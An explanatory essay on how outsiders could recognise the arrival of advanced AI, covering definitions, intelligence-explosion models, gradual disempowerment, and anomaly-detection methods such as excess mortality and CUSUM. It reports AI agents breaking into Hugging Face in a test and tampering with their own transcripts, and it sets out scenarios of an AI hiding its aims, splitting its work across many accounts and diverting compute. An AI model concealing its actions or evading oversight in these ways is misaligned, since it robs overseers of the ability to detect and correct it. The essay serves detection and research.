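# Whether the arrival of advanced AI could be recognised from its effects, and how unexplained large-scale changes are detected

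## What there is to recognise, and who would be looking

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several other companies say they intend to build it. The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI comes to do much of the work, research or decision-making that people did before. Very few people will see that transition from inside one of these companies. Everyone else would need to know what evidence outside the laboratory would show that AGI existed.

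The arrival of advanced AI might be revealed by better products, vanishing jobs, faster economic growth or odd internet traffic. For a while, perhaps nothing would reveal it. Recognising it is difficult partly because people mean different things by AGI, and anyone who chooses a definition also chooses, often without noticing, what would count as evidence.

### Three kinds of definition

*AGI*, a short guide from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, traces an early definition to a 1997 paper on international security. That definition covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Later definitions are mostly based on levels of capability, economic output, or the replacement of human work.

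Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five capability levels in 2023, from "Emerging" (a match for unskilled people at non-physical tasks) to "Superhuman" (better than every skilled person). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a well-educated adult as the standard and specifies tasks for separate abilities such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5 scored 57%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Both definitions rely on test results, which can only be obtained by someone with access to the model. Hendrycks and colleagues add that their measure does not directly predict automation or diffusion, the spread of a new technology into ordinary use. A model that was never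 put to use could score 100% without affecting the economy.

An observer could check definitions based on economic output from company accounts and national statistics, without access to the model. METR lists two such thresholds: $100 billion in profits, and 10% growth in world output. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman suggested a smaller test, whether an AI can quickly turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe this test with some scepticism in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. The weakness of these definitions is that financial results can have many causes. A firm could earn $100 billion from a narrow product, and a general system could earn nothing while its owner kept it in-house.

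Some definitions of AGI are based on AI replacing human work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR's version is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months. An observer using these definitions would look at which tasks people have stopped doing. But "outperform" could mean that the system is able to do the work or that it actually does it. Small changes of wording matter a great deal. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

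The same system can therefore count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that existing systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks, and checked it against competing definitions. The claim held only where performance on a chosen set of tasks was enough. It failed under definitions based on capability levels, on the psychological profile that Hendrycks and colleagues use, and on how efficiently a system learns something new. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI had replaced labour. One person did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is out of date. The best entry in a 2025 competition solved 24% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of learning efficiency, but Sarma and colleagues report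 that a Google model had scored roughly 85% by February 2026. Newer models may change individual verdicts, but the definitions will still measure different things.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could handle tasks nobody had trained them for. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), explains that this position can be reasonable because generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, for example, whereas the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. People who care mainly about level put the date later. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he personally believed his company had reached AGI.

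Microsoft and OpenAI had a financial reason to define AGI in a way that somebody could check, since Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to lapse once AGI arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its versions. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract. An agreement from 2023 reportedly tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025 the companies turned to a panel of independent experts, and OpenAI said its revenue payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI. Six months later OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause. Commercial convenience may explain the change just as well as any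 fault in the definitions. Still, the companies replaced a test for AGI with a calendar date, even though both had lawyers and one had complete access to the models.

### Existence, deployment, transformation

Even people who share a definition can disagree about dates because they are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, distinguish three. *Capability existence* is when a system with the capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. *Operational deployment* is when widely used products or workflows include it. *Societal transformation onset* is when it begins to have measurable effects at significant scale on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. A computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

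So far, AI models have existed for only a short time before being deployed. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and other work before it released GPT-4. In March 2026 outsiders learned of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview weeks before the company announced it, because Anthropic had left documents in an unsecured data store. Anyone who dated the model by its announcement would have been wrong by weeks, and outsiders know this only because of that accident.

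Earlier technologies took a long time to transform the economy after they were deployed. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. Sarma and colleagues do not treat this as a forecast for AI. AI could spread faster because software travels through existing networks and a sufficiently capable system might help to deploy itself. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

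The date that matters depends on what the observer has to do. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists, whereas officials can adapt policies on jobs and retraining in response to effects on the labour market, provided they have set up the systems to do so beforehand. Yet existence, the first of the three events, is the hardest for outsiders to observe, and transformation, the last, is the easiest for them to measure.

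### From a trace to recognition

Four steps lie between an effect in the world and a response to it, and a hidden leak in a rented house illustrates them. The leaking water runs through the meter and leaves a **trace**, an effect that someone who cannot see inside the walls could observe. (A leak on the street side of the meter leaves no trace on it.) The tenant normally uses about 300 litres a day, which is the **baseline**, the amount expected if nothing new is happening. One month the figure is 400, which is an **anomaly** because it is too far above the baseline to explain as ordinary variation. **Attribution** means establishing the cause, perhaps by shutting every tap overnight and reading the meter in the morning. **Recognition** comes when the landlord, who has to pay, accepts that there is a leak and calls a plumber, which may not happen even if the tenant has an excellent case.

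The tenant may also raise a **false alarm**, for example by reporting an anomaly when the household just took more showers in a hot month. How much a reading should count depends on its **likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more probable the reading is under one explanation than under another. Suppose a reading this high occurs in 60 of every 100 months with a leak and in 3 of every 100 months without one. The ratio is then 60 ÷ 3 = 20.

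A leak can still be unlikely after this reading, because leaks are rare. If only one month in 100 has a leak, the odds before anyone reads the meter are 1 to 99. The reading multiplies them by 20, to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, so about five out of six such alarms would be false. Now suppose that the meter moves overnight, with the taps shut, in 95 of 100 leaking houses and 1 of 100 sound ones. Seeing it move multiplies the odds by another 95, to 1,900 to 99, a probability of about 95%, provided the two readings are independent given whether there is a leak. The overnight test is so useful because very little other than a leak moves the meter when the taps are shut.

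Most of the obvious signs of AI are weak evidence that it has arrived. Hiring of junior programmers would be likely to fall if AI had taken over their work, but it would be nearly as likely to fall in an ordinary downturn. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and a fall in hiring should hardly change anyone's mind. People can also start from very different odds, with no past cases to correct them, because AGI is, as Sarma and colleagues note, a one-time event with no resolved forecasts.

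### Who can see what

Staff at AI developers see the most and see it first. Companies use the relevant systems internally before anyone else has them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include people from OpenAI and Anthropic, point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Anthropic has reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By the company's account, AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Outsiders have these numbers because Anthropic chose to publish them. Chan and colleagues call such voluntary reporting incomplete and uneven, and Sarma and colleagues judge that outsiders who tried to infer the same figures from indirect signals would do far worse than companies monitoring themselves.

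Governments can demand information, but Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover a company's internal use of AI for research or do not specify what it must report. This matters less for systems already on the market. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that officials could estimate the capability of these systems from their economic impact, from the state of automation, or by using them. For a secret project, officials would have to rely on spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews.

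Government statisticians watch for transformation by measuring output, employment and productivity. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that AI tools had raised some workers' productivity, but no effect was visible in the aggregate figures. Unchanged aggregate figures are therefore poor evidence that a capability does not exist.

Network operators and cloud companies can see the traffic from AI agents, which are systems that take actions with software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. Unless it runs on its own hardware, a highly capable agent has to send its reasoning through one of the few companies that run the largest models. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) calls this bottleneck the most reliable structural detection point now available, but rates the feasibility of monitoring it as only medium. The paper draws on interviews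 with 14 specialists about detecting AI outside human control. Agents that run locally avoid the bottleneck, and the companies that hold the traffic records are not the ones looking for AI risks.

Independent researchers work from public material such as code repositories, procurement records, incident databases, and conversations with AI systems that users post online. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 such transcripts and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which an AI appeared to pursue hidden aims. Bollinger and colleagues report that the monthly count grew 4.9-fold between October 2025 and March 2026. This is evidence from outside the laboratories, but wider use of agents would raise the count even if the models behaved as before.

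The public supplies those transcripts and otherwise sees products. That is a good view of deployment and almost no view of what precedes it.

### An open transition, a secret one, a concealed one

How much these observers could learn depends on who, if anyone, is hiding something. In an *open and gradual* transition, nobody is. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, lists pressures toward openness: the need to earn money from models, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. There would be many traces, but it would be hard to tell them apart from ordinary economic change and to get people to agree on what they mean.

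In a *fast and secret* transition, people inside a company or a state hide it. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public release. The worry is an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. Whether one occurs depends partly on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new discoveries become harder to make. Chan and colleagues express this as a number, *r*, where a value above 1 means that progress speeds up, and they cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. At that speed, a company would make about two and a half years of progress, measured at today's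 pace, in the three months between releases of quarterly statistics.

The estimates are uncertain, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might stop the process. But it could rely on better software alone, with no new hardware for outsiders to notice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concludes that it could be "virtually impossible to detect from the outside". Nobody has observed such a process, however, and the conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that no insider reveals it.

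In a transition *concealed by the AI itself*, the developer's staff are outsiders too. Bollinger and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. An agent could escape its original environment and acquire resources, or an agent that an institution had properly installed could exceed its instructions while giving plausible reasons for its actions. They consider the second possible with existing capabilities. It might not require sophisticated deception, since operators tend to check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful.

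There are early signs of AI systems concealing their activity. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in 2026 also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Fried reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, though the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. If an AI can alter its developer's records, a traffic log at an unrelated company may be better evidence than anything the developer has.

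## Why a transition might leave no obvious mark

A transition to advanced AI might leave little trace, even in good records such as traffic logs, for any of three reasons. AI might spread so slowly that its effects merge with ordinary growth. People might lose influence through a series of changes that each look like an improvement. Or a capable AI might hide. These reasons do not depend on one another, and more than one could apply.

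### Slow diffusion

Nobody who watched the first atomic test could doubt that the bomb worked, and the weapon helped to end a war within weeks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, use this comparison in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They expect AGI to be the opposite: nobody will be able to point to the moment when it first exists, and it will have no immediate effect on the world. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

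1. AI changes the economy only where people and organisations put it to use.
2. Putting it to use takes new products, trained staff, reorganised firms and new laws, all of which move at the speed of people and institutions.
3. No level of capability removes the need for that work.
4. The effects of AGI will therefore arrive over decades, with no visible jump when the capability appears.

The argument depends mostly on its second and third premises. Narayanan and Kapoor support these with cases where the obstacle is not technical. An AI might know enough to be a medical researcher, but it could not do the job unless society let it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not do. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs of keeping it.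 A laboratory test therefore cannot settle whether a system outperforms people at their jobs, because the answer depends partly on what society allows the system to do. In the first essay they concluded that people could identify AGI only in retrospect, but by the time of the guide they doubted that even this was possible.

In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each measured differently. Benchmarks measure new methods. Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps people with a task, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption. Economic indicators measure the final stage, in which organisations adapt, so tracking them alone leaves out the first three stages.

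Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, came to a similar view after looking for the effects of earlier inventions in economic growth figures. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that he could not see the effect of the computer or the iPhone, because each spread so gradually that its contribution blended into the same curve. He expects the same of AI, with growth staying at about 2% a year. Even in call centres, which he considers unusually easy to automate, he expects AI to do about 80% of the work while people supervise it and do the rest. He would also wait a year or two before concluding that any job cuts were lasting, since firms might rehire.

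Patel disagreed. Computers and phones made workers more productive, he argued, whereas AGI would be labour itself, as if billions of extra people had joined the economy. Nobody has to plan how a talented immigrant will fit in, because the immigrant finds a job or starts a company, and AI workers might do the same. He pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by 10% or more a year for decades, and that growth rose from about 0.2% to 2% in the Industrial Revolution. The last example suggests that such a change could be hard to notice as it happens because, as Patel says, a close look at 1770 or 1870 would not reveal one key invention behind the acceleration.

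Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that Karpathy was partly denying the premise that AGI would exist. This seems right, since Karpathy told Patel that he expected something that would succeed at some tasks and fail at others, not a "completely intelligent, fully flexible, fully general human in a box". Karpathy and Patel disagree more about whether anything that should be called AGI is coming than about how an economy would respond to it.

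The immigrant in Patel's comparison enters a country whose laws already let people sign contracts, hold licences and take responsibility for their mistakes. Even a capable AI has no such standing, so somebody would have to change the rules or accept responsibility for it. But much of the work of adopting AI is routine, such as connecting databases and rewriting procedures, and a capable AI could do a lot of it. The delays most likely to remain are those that people impose deliberately or cannot agree to remove.

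### AI research that speeds itself up

An AI company faces few of these delays when it uses its own models. It can put a new model to work on its research almost as soon as the model is ready. This is the basis of the intelligence explosion argument, which Chan and colleagues describe as a loop. AI systems that can do research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which add to the workforce again.

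The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

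The standard model of how such a workforce would affect progress represents the quality of AI software by a number *A*. Once AI does all the research, and if computing power and data do not run short, the model gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra research labour, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up only if *r*, which is λ divided by β, exceeds 1. Averaging the central estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, about the current pace, nine doublings take 17 months, which is how Chan and colleagues arrive at a tenfold acceleration in about a year and a half.

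The estimates behind this calculation are uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90% interval for *r* includes values below 1, at which progress would fade. The historical data also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from hardware, which would make *r* too high. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make *r* too low.

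The philosopher Toby Ord found a different problem with equations like the one above, which treat improvement as continuous. Real feedback comes in rounds, because someone has to build a better system before it can help with the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord calls the length of a round the *generation time* and proves that capability can head towards infinity at a finite date only if generation times shrink towards zero quickly enough. If each round takes some minimum time, this can't happen, however large the gain per round.

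In the calculation above, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. This suggests that the later doublings are less certain than the earlier ones. It does not refute the calculation, because one training run might deliver several doublings and developers can also improve a model without retraining it. Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off. Even this pattern of growth could overwhelm society.

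Ord also concludes that returns over a finite period cannot show whether a process will explode. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the pattern would look like the start of a runaway process, but it would also fit a curve that never becomes vertical. Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times.

Developers have published some evidence that AI has started to speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic adds that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people and may never do so. Code is also a rough measure of research, because a company can write much more of it without learning proportionally more.

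Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues tested research ability more directly in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups and rejected both. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. The researchers also acknowledge that they are known for doubting this kind of self-improvement.

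They use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, to explain why such weaknesses matter. If AI did half of a research project a hundred times faster and the rest stayed the same, the project would still take 50.5% as long as before, so progress would not quite double in speed. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. Extrapolating from recent trends, they tentatively expect AI to handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. Narayanan himself, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), accepts that AI's abilities in software engineering and AI research are advancing very rapidly.

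Much depends on whether developers can make this progress in the laboratory. Second Thoughts' newsletter essay *Lab vs. Life* identifies the view that they cannot as one of the key assumptions in Narayanan and Kapoor's position. If some lessons come only from watching customers use a product, AI research cannot get far ahead of adoption. The assumption looks weakest in coding and AI research, where feedback is quick and automatic, and much stronger in biology, where an experiment may take months.

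The two sides may each be right about half of the process, with research speeding up while adoption does not. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) makes the point that even explosive progress inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life. This combination would make AI's progress harder for an outside observer to judge than either half alone. If developers worked at ten times the present pace, they would make fifty years of progress at today's rate in the five years a hospital might spend adopting an AI system, and the hospital's results would reveal very little about what AI could do by then.

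MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest where signs would appear first. They expect research to speed up most in fields that depend on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in particle physics or drug development. Institutions would hardly speed up. The American drug regulator, for instance, must give 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and it held the key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. A sudden run of discoveries in mathematics alongside an unchanged economy would fit an intelligence explosion quite well, but it would also fit AI that was exceptional only at mathematics.

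### Losing influence one improvement at a time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge while AI spreads. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which people lose control and may never agree that anything has gone wrong. *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the fact that machine learning is best at pursuing measurable goals. A police force can count complaints more easily than it can measure safety. At first, an AI that helps to reduce complaints does so by preventing crime. As the AI gets better at the task and crime becomes harder to reduce further, the easiest way to keep complaints falling may be to hide police failures or discourage people from complaining, a change that a chart of complaints would not show.

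Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to whole institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Its main steps are these:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI will be able to fill more and more of these roles better or more cheaply, and organisations that refuse to use it will lose to those that do.
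3. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and votes and consumer choices have less effect.
4. Human influence could therefore decline a long way, perhaps permanently, without any AI rebelling and without any single event that people would resist.

Each step in a transition can look sensible. Suppose a bank has an AI screen loan applications, and decisions become faster and more accurate. The manager who signs them off finds fewer mistakes and starts to approve them without reading them. A rival saves money by removing its manager altogether, so the bank does the same. The regulator can no longer keep up with the volume of lending and buys an AI to check it. Everyone involved can point to a real gain, and the bank would lose customers if it reversed course alone. But by then nobody at the bank or the regulator can explain why a particular family was refused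 a mortgage.

Growth might stay strong throughout the transition. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AGI can do all economically valuable work using computing power. Every task that is essential to growth is automated, and people keep some of the inessential ones. From then on, growth comes from adding more computing power. National accounts would record a boom, even though growth no longer depended on human labour.

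Karpathy told Patel that he thought the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of both understanding and control. Patel answered that the two are different. An American president understands only a small part of what the government does but has a lot of power over it. This objection matters because shareholders and voters would keep their legal rights in an automated economy, and they could ask AI advisers to explain what was happening. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly distinguish AI's *capability* from its *power*, which depends on what people allow it to do.

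These replies work only if the advisers are honest and people can still act on what they learn. Christiano imagined investors whose AI advisers manipulate them into believing their money is having an effect. Kulveit and colleagues worry even about obedient AI, because competition can still force a company that follows its owners' instructions perfectly to replace its staff. Millions of separate people and firms also share the power to withhold permission, and each may have good reasons to grant it. Still, the case rests mainly on theory and historical comparison. When asked how control would be lost, Karpathy described rival autonomous systems fighting one another and compared his account to a science fiction novel.

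To measure the decline, Kulveit and colleagues suggest recording AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, along with comparable measures for culture and government. These figures would show how much people had delegated but not whether they had lost control, because AI's share would also rise if everyone were happily delegating chores. Chan and colleagues address control more directly by suggesting that AI companies report where AI takes part in important research decisions and how people oversee it. It might be most informative to record how often people overrule an AI and whether their decisions stand. If a bank's staff never overruled its loan system, either the system would be excellent or the staff would have stopped checking, and the bank could find out which by planting a few errors.

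### An AI that hides

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more deliberate kind of invisibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). His account of an AI takeover has four phases. People build a system that still depends on them, the system becomes able to improve itself, it prepares in secret, and finally it acts openly. During the secret phase it conceals how capable it has become and behaves cooperatively. It might persuade someone to give it internet access, or break through its restrictions, and then earn or steal money to buy more computing power. The reasoning is as follows:

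1. An AI whose aims conflict with its developers' aims could expect them to stop it if they found out.
2. It would therefore do better by hiding its aims and abilities until nobody could stop it.
3. A sufficiently capable AI would be able to do so.
4. Outsiders might therefore see nothing unusual until it was too late to respond.

One way to look for such an AI is to search for unexplained success. An anonymous trading account might beat the market month after month. A new player might rise to the top of an online game with flawless tactics, or a single programmer might publish excellent code faster than a team could sustain. But an AI careful enough to hide would avoid such conspicuous success. It could divide its work among many accounts with different styles, as the operators of social media bots already do, and accept modest profits from each.

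The search would also produce many false alarms. If a million trading accounts each had an even chance of beating the market in any month, about 30 of them would do so 15 times in a row by luck. Other winners would have inside information. Finding no suspicious winners would be little evidence against a hidden agent, because the result would be about as likely with a careful agent as with none (a likelihood ratio close to 1). The search is better suited to catching a careless AI, or a company testing a new model under a false name.

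An AI can hide its abilities more easily than its use of resources. It has to run on chips, and every purchase of computing power involves a seller, a bill and a payment. An AI hiding inside its developer's data centre would not need to buy computing power, but it would be using machines that the company schedules and pays for. If it secretly made its software twice as efficient, however, it could do its assigned work in half the time and use the rest for itself, while the machines appeared as busy as before. Physical tasks are harder to conceal because, for now, they require people, any of whom might tell others.

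The few known attempts at concealment failed, at least in part. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to alter their own transcripts, and investigators found out. Such cases may make concealment look harder than it is, because nobody would know about an attempt that had succeeded. But they do show that AI systems can attempt concealment before they are good at it. If abilities improve gradually, people should have a chance to learn from clumsy attempts before competent ones occur.

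A 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about the future of AI, suggests watching for a *self-sufficient AI population*, which a hidden AI would eventually need. It defines this as a set of AI systems, with supporting infrastructure, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first they might only have to make their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. But they would also have to repair power stations and replace worn-out hardware. To keep growing, they would need robots to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, turn them into chips and construct buildings to house the chips. No existing AI is close to self-sufficient. The author thinks such a population might exist within five years and probably will within ten.

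An AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy its own means of survival. An AI trying to take over would therefore have reason to reduce its dependence on people, and an observer could look for steps in that direction. Unlike highly successful trading, many of these steps require physical facilities, and some of these, such as chip factories, are difficult to disguise.

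Honest businesses will take many of the same steps. The essay predicts that AI companies and chip manufacturers will race to automate their operations because automation will be faster and cheaper, so chip factories would probably use more robots whether or not any AI had plans of its own. An observer would learn more from steps that served no owner's purpose, such as an AI acquiring computing power that nobody had asked for, or keeping a working copy of itself outside its developer's control. Looking for self-sufficiency would also miss some cases. According to the essay, an AI might control the world while people still did its physical work, or might trick or force them into building what it needed. The essay also predicts a confusing period in which people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and nobody knows whether they could be replaced.

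### What an observer would see

| Argument | What someone outside the companies would see | What might distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow diffusion | Better AI products, but growth close to its usual rate for years | Benchmarks and product studies improve long before economic indicators |
| Intelligence explosion | An ordinary economy at first, then rapid advances in fields that need few physical experiments | Shorter generation times and more research without human help, if developers report them |
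| Gradual disempowerment | Rising output and improving performance figures, with people taking part in fewer decisions | People rarely overrule AI, and their decisions have little effect when they do |
| Concealment by an AI | Nothing unusual, or a few clumsy attempts that people catch | Computing power, money or copies of the AI that serve no owner's purpose |

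## How a large unexplained change is detected in data

Public health officials sometimes notice that something is killing people before they know what it is. They count deaths from all causes and compare the total with the number they expected. The difference is *excess mortality*. *The mortality burden related to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021* explains that during the Covid-19 pandemic this included people who died of the virus without a correct diagnosis and people who died of other diseases because they could not get treatment. Official Covid counts depended on who got tested and how doctors filled in death certificates. A count of all deaths avoids both problems, according to *Excess all-cause mortality in the USA and Europe during the COVID-19 pandemic*. EuroMOMO, a European network, has made this comparison every week since 2009, so an analyst following its figures could have seen the surge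 in deaths in 2020 without having heard of the virus.

The same method could in principle reveal AI's effects on job advertisements, electricity use or scientific papers. It requires a baseline, a measure of the excess over it, and a threshold at which the excess is large enough to investigate.

The baseline is difficult to estimate because nobody can observe how many people would have died without the pandemic. *Assessing excess mortality in times of pandemics based on principal component analysis* traces the method back to early American studies of influenza, which used the median of the previous seven years. Many of the first Covid studies averaged deaths in the same week or month over several earlier years, as *Sensitivity Analysis of Excess Mortality due to the COVID‐19 Pandemic* reports. An average is misleading if deaths were already rising or falling. Suppose a town's yearly deaths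 from heart disease were 100, 98, 96, 94 and 92. The average is 96, but the trend points to 90. If 97 people die the next year, the excess is 1 measured against the average and 7 measured against the trend. Barbiellini Amidei, Fedeli and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Overall and Cause-Specific Excess Mortality during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared four methods on deaths in the Italian region of Veneto and, for this reason, looked separately at causes of death with different trends.

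Analysts also have to decide which past events count as normal. An earlier analysis by the researchers who produced *A comprehensive analysis of all-cause and cause-specific excess deaths in 30 countries* left weeks with heatwaves and influenza outbreaks out of its baseline, and estimated 89,100 excess deaths in Italy and 25,900 in Germany. Leaving out these weeks lowers the expected number of deaths, so some deaths that happen in any ordinary winter are counted as excess. Such choices can decide the result when a change is small, but hardly matter when it is enormous.

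### Adding up small departures

Suppose a district has 100 deaths in an average week, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its ordinary ups and downs) of 10. A simple rule is to raise an alarm whenever a week's deaths are more than three standard deviations from the average, which means above 130 or below 70. Chance alone would set off this alarm about once in 370 weeks. But if something raises the average to 110, a week above 130 is still rare, and the alarm takes 44 weeks on average to go off. It takes this long because the rule checks each week separately, so a long run of slightly high weeks does not trigger it.

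The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lectures, gives the rule for detecting a rise:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − mean − k)

Here *x*(t) is this week's figure, and S(t) is a running total that starts at zero. The analyst raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, *h*. Subtracting the allowance *k* each week keeps the total near zero unless the figures are persistently high. The total never falls below zero, so a long quiet spell doesn't make a later change harder to notice.

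Common settings are half a standard deviation for *k* and five standard deviations for *h*, or 5 and 50 deaths in this district. If 112 people die in the first week, S is 112 − 100 − 5 = 7. If 98 die in the second, S falls back to 0. Weeks of 115, 109 and 117 deaths then take it to 10, 14 and 26. None of these weeks would trigger the simple rule, but S is already halfway to an alarm. If the average really has risen to 110, S grows by about 5 a week and reaches 50 in about ten weeks. The analyst can also estimate that the change began just after S was last at zero.

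To detect falls as well, the analyst keeps a second total that works in the opposite direction. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm when the analyst uses both totals. The figures come from *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide by the statistical software maker JMP.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) |
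|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM is far better at detecting modest changes and slightly worse at detecting very large ones. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other rule with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of exactly twice *k* faster on average. But the analyst has to choose *k* beforehand, which means guessing how large the change will be.

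The table counts observations rather than days. Ten observations take ten days in a daily series but two and a half years in a quarterly one, such as economic growth.

### Watching ten thousand series

Nobody knows which quantity AI would change first, so an observer might watch many series, such as job advertisements for each occupation, electricity use in each district and traffic to each large website. Suppose the observer checks 10,000 series every day with the settings above. Each produces a false alarm about once in 465 days, so together they produce 10,000 ÷ 465, or about 20 false alarms a day. If one series really shifts by one standard deviation, the observer needs about ten days to detect it, and in that time the others produce more than 200 false alarms.

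Raising the threshold, *h*, reduces false alarms but makes small changes much slower to detect. Bourazas gives a formula in which the time between false alarms grows roughly exponentially with *h*. By that formula, raising *h* from 5 to about 14 standard deviations would reduce false alarms across all 10,000 series from 20 a day to one a year. A shift of one standard deviation would still set off an alarm after about 28 days, but a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which took 139 days to detect at the old threshold, would take about 40 years.

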